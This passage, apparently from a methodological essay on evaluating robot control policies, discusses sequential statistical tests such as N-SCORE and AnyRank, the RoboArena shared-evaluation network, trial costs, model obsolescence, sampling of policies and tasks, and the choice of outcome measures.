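where *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>0</sub> are the new and old policies' scores, each between 0 and 1. The weight *ξ* is also between 0 and 1 and may depend only on earlier trials. With *ξ* = 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the total by 1.5, and a pair in which only the old one succeeds halves it. If the new policy is no better, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the researchers look. Eight wins in a row would bring it to 1.5<sup>8</sup> = 25.6, and they could stop.

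On existing robot data, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard tests that use a fixed number of trials. Giving partial credit for unfinished tasks generally separated policies faster than scoring only success or failure. Even with these methods, policies that perform similarly still take many trials to tell apart.

AnyRank, the method from Badithela and colleagues, extends N-SCORE to several policies. Ranking 12 policies involves 66 comparisons, and the usual way to keep the overall risk of a wrong ranking at 10% is to divide it equally, which allows each comparison a risk of about 0.15%. AnyRank instead shares the risk allowance of each settled comparison among those still undecided. With three comparisons and an overall risk of 30%, each could start with 10%. After one is settled, the other two have 15% each, and after a second is settled, the last has the full 30%. AnyRank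 also runs more trials of the policies whose comparisons are still undecided. On four RoboArena policies, it needed about half as many trials as the usual method.

A complete ranking still takes many trials. In simulated data with a limit of 500 trials per policy, Badithela and colleagues needed 2,480 trials to settle 44 of the 45 comparisons between ten policies. For 15 policies, raising the limit to 5,000 increased the total from 6,705 trials to about 38,000 and settled only four more comparisons, because a few pairs were nearly tied. The 600-trial plan is feasible because it doesn't try to settle every pair.

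If the plan used AnyRank, it would need a different outcome. Stopping early can bias the measured success rates, so the researchers should not calculate the registered correlation from them. They could instead count how many of the settled pairs the instruction-swap score ordered correctly. These pairs would not be independent, since each policy appears in up to 11 of them, and they would tend to be the easy ones. Sequential testing is better suited to claims about two policies, such as whether a repaired policy beats one with a fix for the wrong cause.

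The guarantees also assume that trials are independent and come from the same range of tasks and conditions. Reorganising the laboratory halfway through would violate this. Badithela and colleagues checked the real data for 34 policies and found no significant drift. If AnyRank starts from a guess about the ranking, the researchers must set the resulting division of risk before the first trial.

### Sharing the robots

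*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spreads the evaluation of robot policies over seven universities. An evaluator asks a central server for two policies and receives only the addresses of the computers that run them. The evaluator sets up any scene, writes an instruction, and runs both policies from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and records which one was better and why.

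The first study collected 612 such comparisons of seven policies. Evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, making 4,284 rollouts in total, and Atreya and colleagues ranked the policies by average progress over all of these to get a reference ranking. Rankings from the paired comparisons matched this reference better than the ranking from a conventional evaluation with 17 tasks and 44 trials per policy. This test somewhat favours RoboArena, because the reference ranking comes from the same scenes as the paired comparisons and includes their rollouts.

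The network doesn't reduce the number of trials that a ranking needs. An evaluator earns one credit for each comparison they run and can spend it on a comparison that includes their own policy, so a team that needs 300 comparisons normally has to run 300 for others. In return, the team gets a much wider range of scenes. Teams can save robot time by reusing rollouts. If ten teams registered different diagnostics and tested them all on the same 600 rollouts, each would need only a tenth of the robot time. They would all have to register before the results appeared.

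RoboArena also limits what a team can claim. It uses only the DROID robot setup, and its evaluators choose the tasks, so a team can't easily use it to measure the effect of changing one condition. The original seven policies all used PaliGemma or π0 as their base model, too few model families for the plan above. Atreya and colleagues have not tested how well the network would resist evaluators who deliberately give misleading scores.

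Its preference-based rankings need care because they can favor a policy that makes less progress on average. Badithela and colleagues give an example with two policies. One completes the task 70% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing, while the other always gets 80% or 90% of the way. The first wins 70% of the comparisons, although its average progress is 70% and the other's is 85%. A test of whether a score predicts progress should therefore use the progress scores rather than the rankings.

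Laboratories can also share work by building low-cost copies of the same setup. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) describes a real-robot benchmark with ten tasks and about $1,050 of hardware, which laboratories reproduce by matching camera images and lighting. It criticises services that run other people's policies remotely for slowing development and making the process less transparent. Pooling results assumes that the copies are similar enough, which the laboratories could check by running one policy at every site. A pass on a low-cost arm would leave more expensive robots untested.

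### Cost and obsolescence

The first objection is that hardware trials take too long. Understanding Robots, a website about robot capabilities, reports that the startup Pantograph took a day and a half to run 160 trials on six robots. At that rate, 600 trials would take six robots nearly six days, or one robot about 34. The resulting interval would still be wide, and a small laboratory could instead use that month to train and try out several new policies.

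NVIDIA argues for simulation on these grounds. It calculates that even 70 trials with 90% success leave an interval from 80.5% to 95.9%, while 1,030 would narrow it to about 2 points either way. A simulator can run that many trials far more easily than a laboratory can, but the extra trials make the estimate of simulated success more precise without making it more relevant to a real robot. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, still lists as an open question whether researchers can validate benchmark scores against real robots of many kinds, which they can answer only by running enough real trials.

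A large laboratory could run all 600 trials. According to Arkhangelskiy's review, the evaluation of RT-1, an earlier robot policy, took about 3,000 trials, and that of its successor, RT-2, took about 6,000. Running 600 trials is reasonable for a diagnostic that many teams will use to choose policies. It often isn't for one laboratory's internal tool. In that case the laboratory can make the narrower claim about its own checkpoint, but the number of trials required doesn't justify making the broad claim without the test.

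The objection that the study may become obsolete is harder to answer. *Vision-Language-Action Models* notes that NVIDIA previewed GR00T N2, a world-action model, in March 2026. Later that year came Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which control robot arms by planning the task and writing code instead of outputting actions as a VLA does. A study that began in January with four families of VLAs could therefore finish with a sound result about policies that people were already replacing.

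How much this matters depends on the diagnostic. The instruction-swap score needs only the robot's behaviour, so researchers could compute it for a Gemini model and run a smaller follow-up test. A score that uses activations from a VLA's action expert has no equivalent in a program that writes code. In either case, the old result does not automatically extend to the new design, so a claim should name the model families tested and the date of the test, and its users should expect to repeat the test when the design changes.

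### No population to sample from

A confidence interval is easiest to interpret when the cases are a random sample from a known population. Nobody has a list of all robot policies, and the released ones are not typical. According to Understanding Robots, almost no one independently evaluates the best American models. Most American models on public leaderboards come from organisations with reasons to release them, such as NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI. The interval from 0.42 to 0.94 therefore can't be generalised to all VLAs, however carefully the researchers run the trials.

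The invented plan could define a smaller population of policies. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* set five criteria for its July 2026 selection, including an available checkpoint and no dependence on a closed remote service, and it describes its models as a deliberately bounded set of cases, not a census. If the plan set similar criteria and drew its 12 policies at random from the eligible list, the interval would describe that list. If the policies aren't a random sample, a permutation test can still estimate how often chance alone would produce as strong a match between score and success among those 12. For a correlation of 0.8, the p-value would be below 0.01 if the policies were independent.

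Neither method covers models that their owners won't release. Extending the result to those models means judging how similar they are to the tested ones. The extension is more plausible if the score has already worked on a model family very different from the ones used to develop it.

Tasks have the same problem. *Understanding Robots* describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, briefly led the simulation leaderboard of RoboDojo, which has 42 tasks. It did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but struggled with precise movements. A few more precision tasks might have put another model first. The researchers should therefore describe the range of tasks as carefully as the range of policies, and check whether the correlation holds when they leave out each type of task in turn.

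### Exploration and bad outcome measures

Many useful diagnostics will never go through such a test, and most don't need to. Developers use them to choose the next experiment, and a wrong choice may waste only an afternoon. In an example from Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a policy for serving pancakes succeeded in only 4 of 23 trials. A checklist of steps showed that it had flipped the pancake every time but had picked it up afterwards in only five trials. The developers could see where to look without 12 policies or a registry.

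This objection is right about exploration. The pancake checklist describes what happened in those trials, so it doesn't need external validation. Validation becomes necessary when someone else relies on a broader claim, for instance by rejecting a policy because of its instruction-swap score. Until then, a paper can report the score and say that it may predict real success. Later papers may cite that suggestion as an established result, so the original paper should say clearly that it hasn't been validated.

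The last objection is that registration can't fix a bad outcome measure, and may make one look more credible. Arkhangelskiy compared four policies that moved objects between bins. GR00T N1.6 placed the most objects within 30 seconds per item, π0.5 had the highest speed relative to a person when averaged over object types, and ACT had the highest probability of finishing an item faster than a person. A team could register any of these measures in good faith, and its choice would change which policy ranked best. GR00T N1.6 and π0.5 were too close to separate statistically, so part of the disagreement is noise, but ACT's results differed from theirs in a way that no single number could capture.

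Registration does not establish whether the measure reflects what a user of the robot needs, so readers still have to judge that. The team can help by naming one main outcome and reporting the others. If the measure proves faulty, the team should publish the registered result alongside the corrected one, and test the corrected measure on new trials before relying on it.
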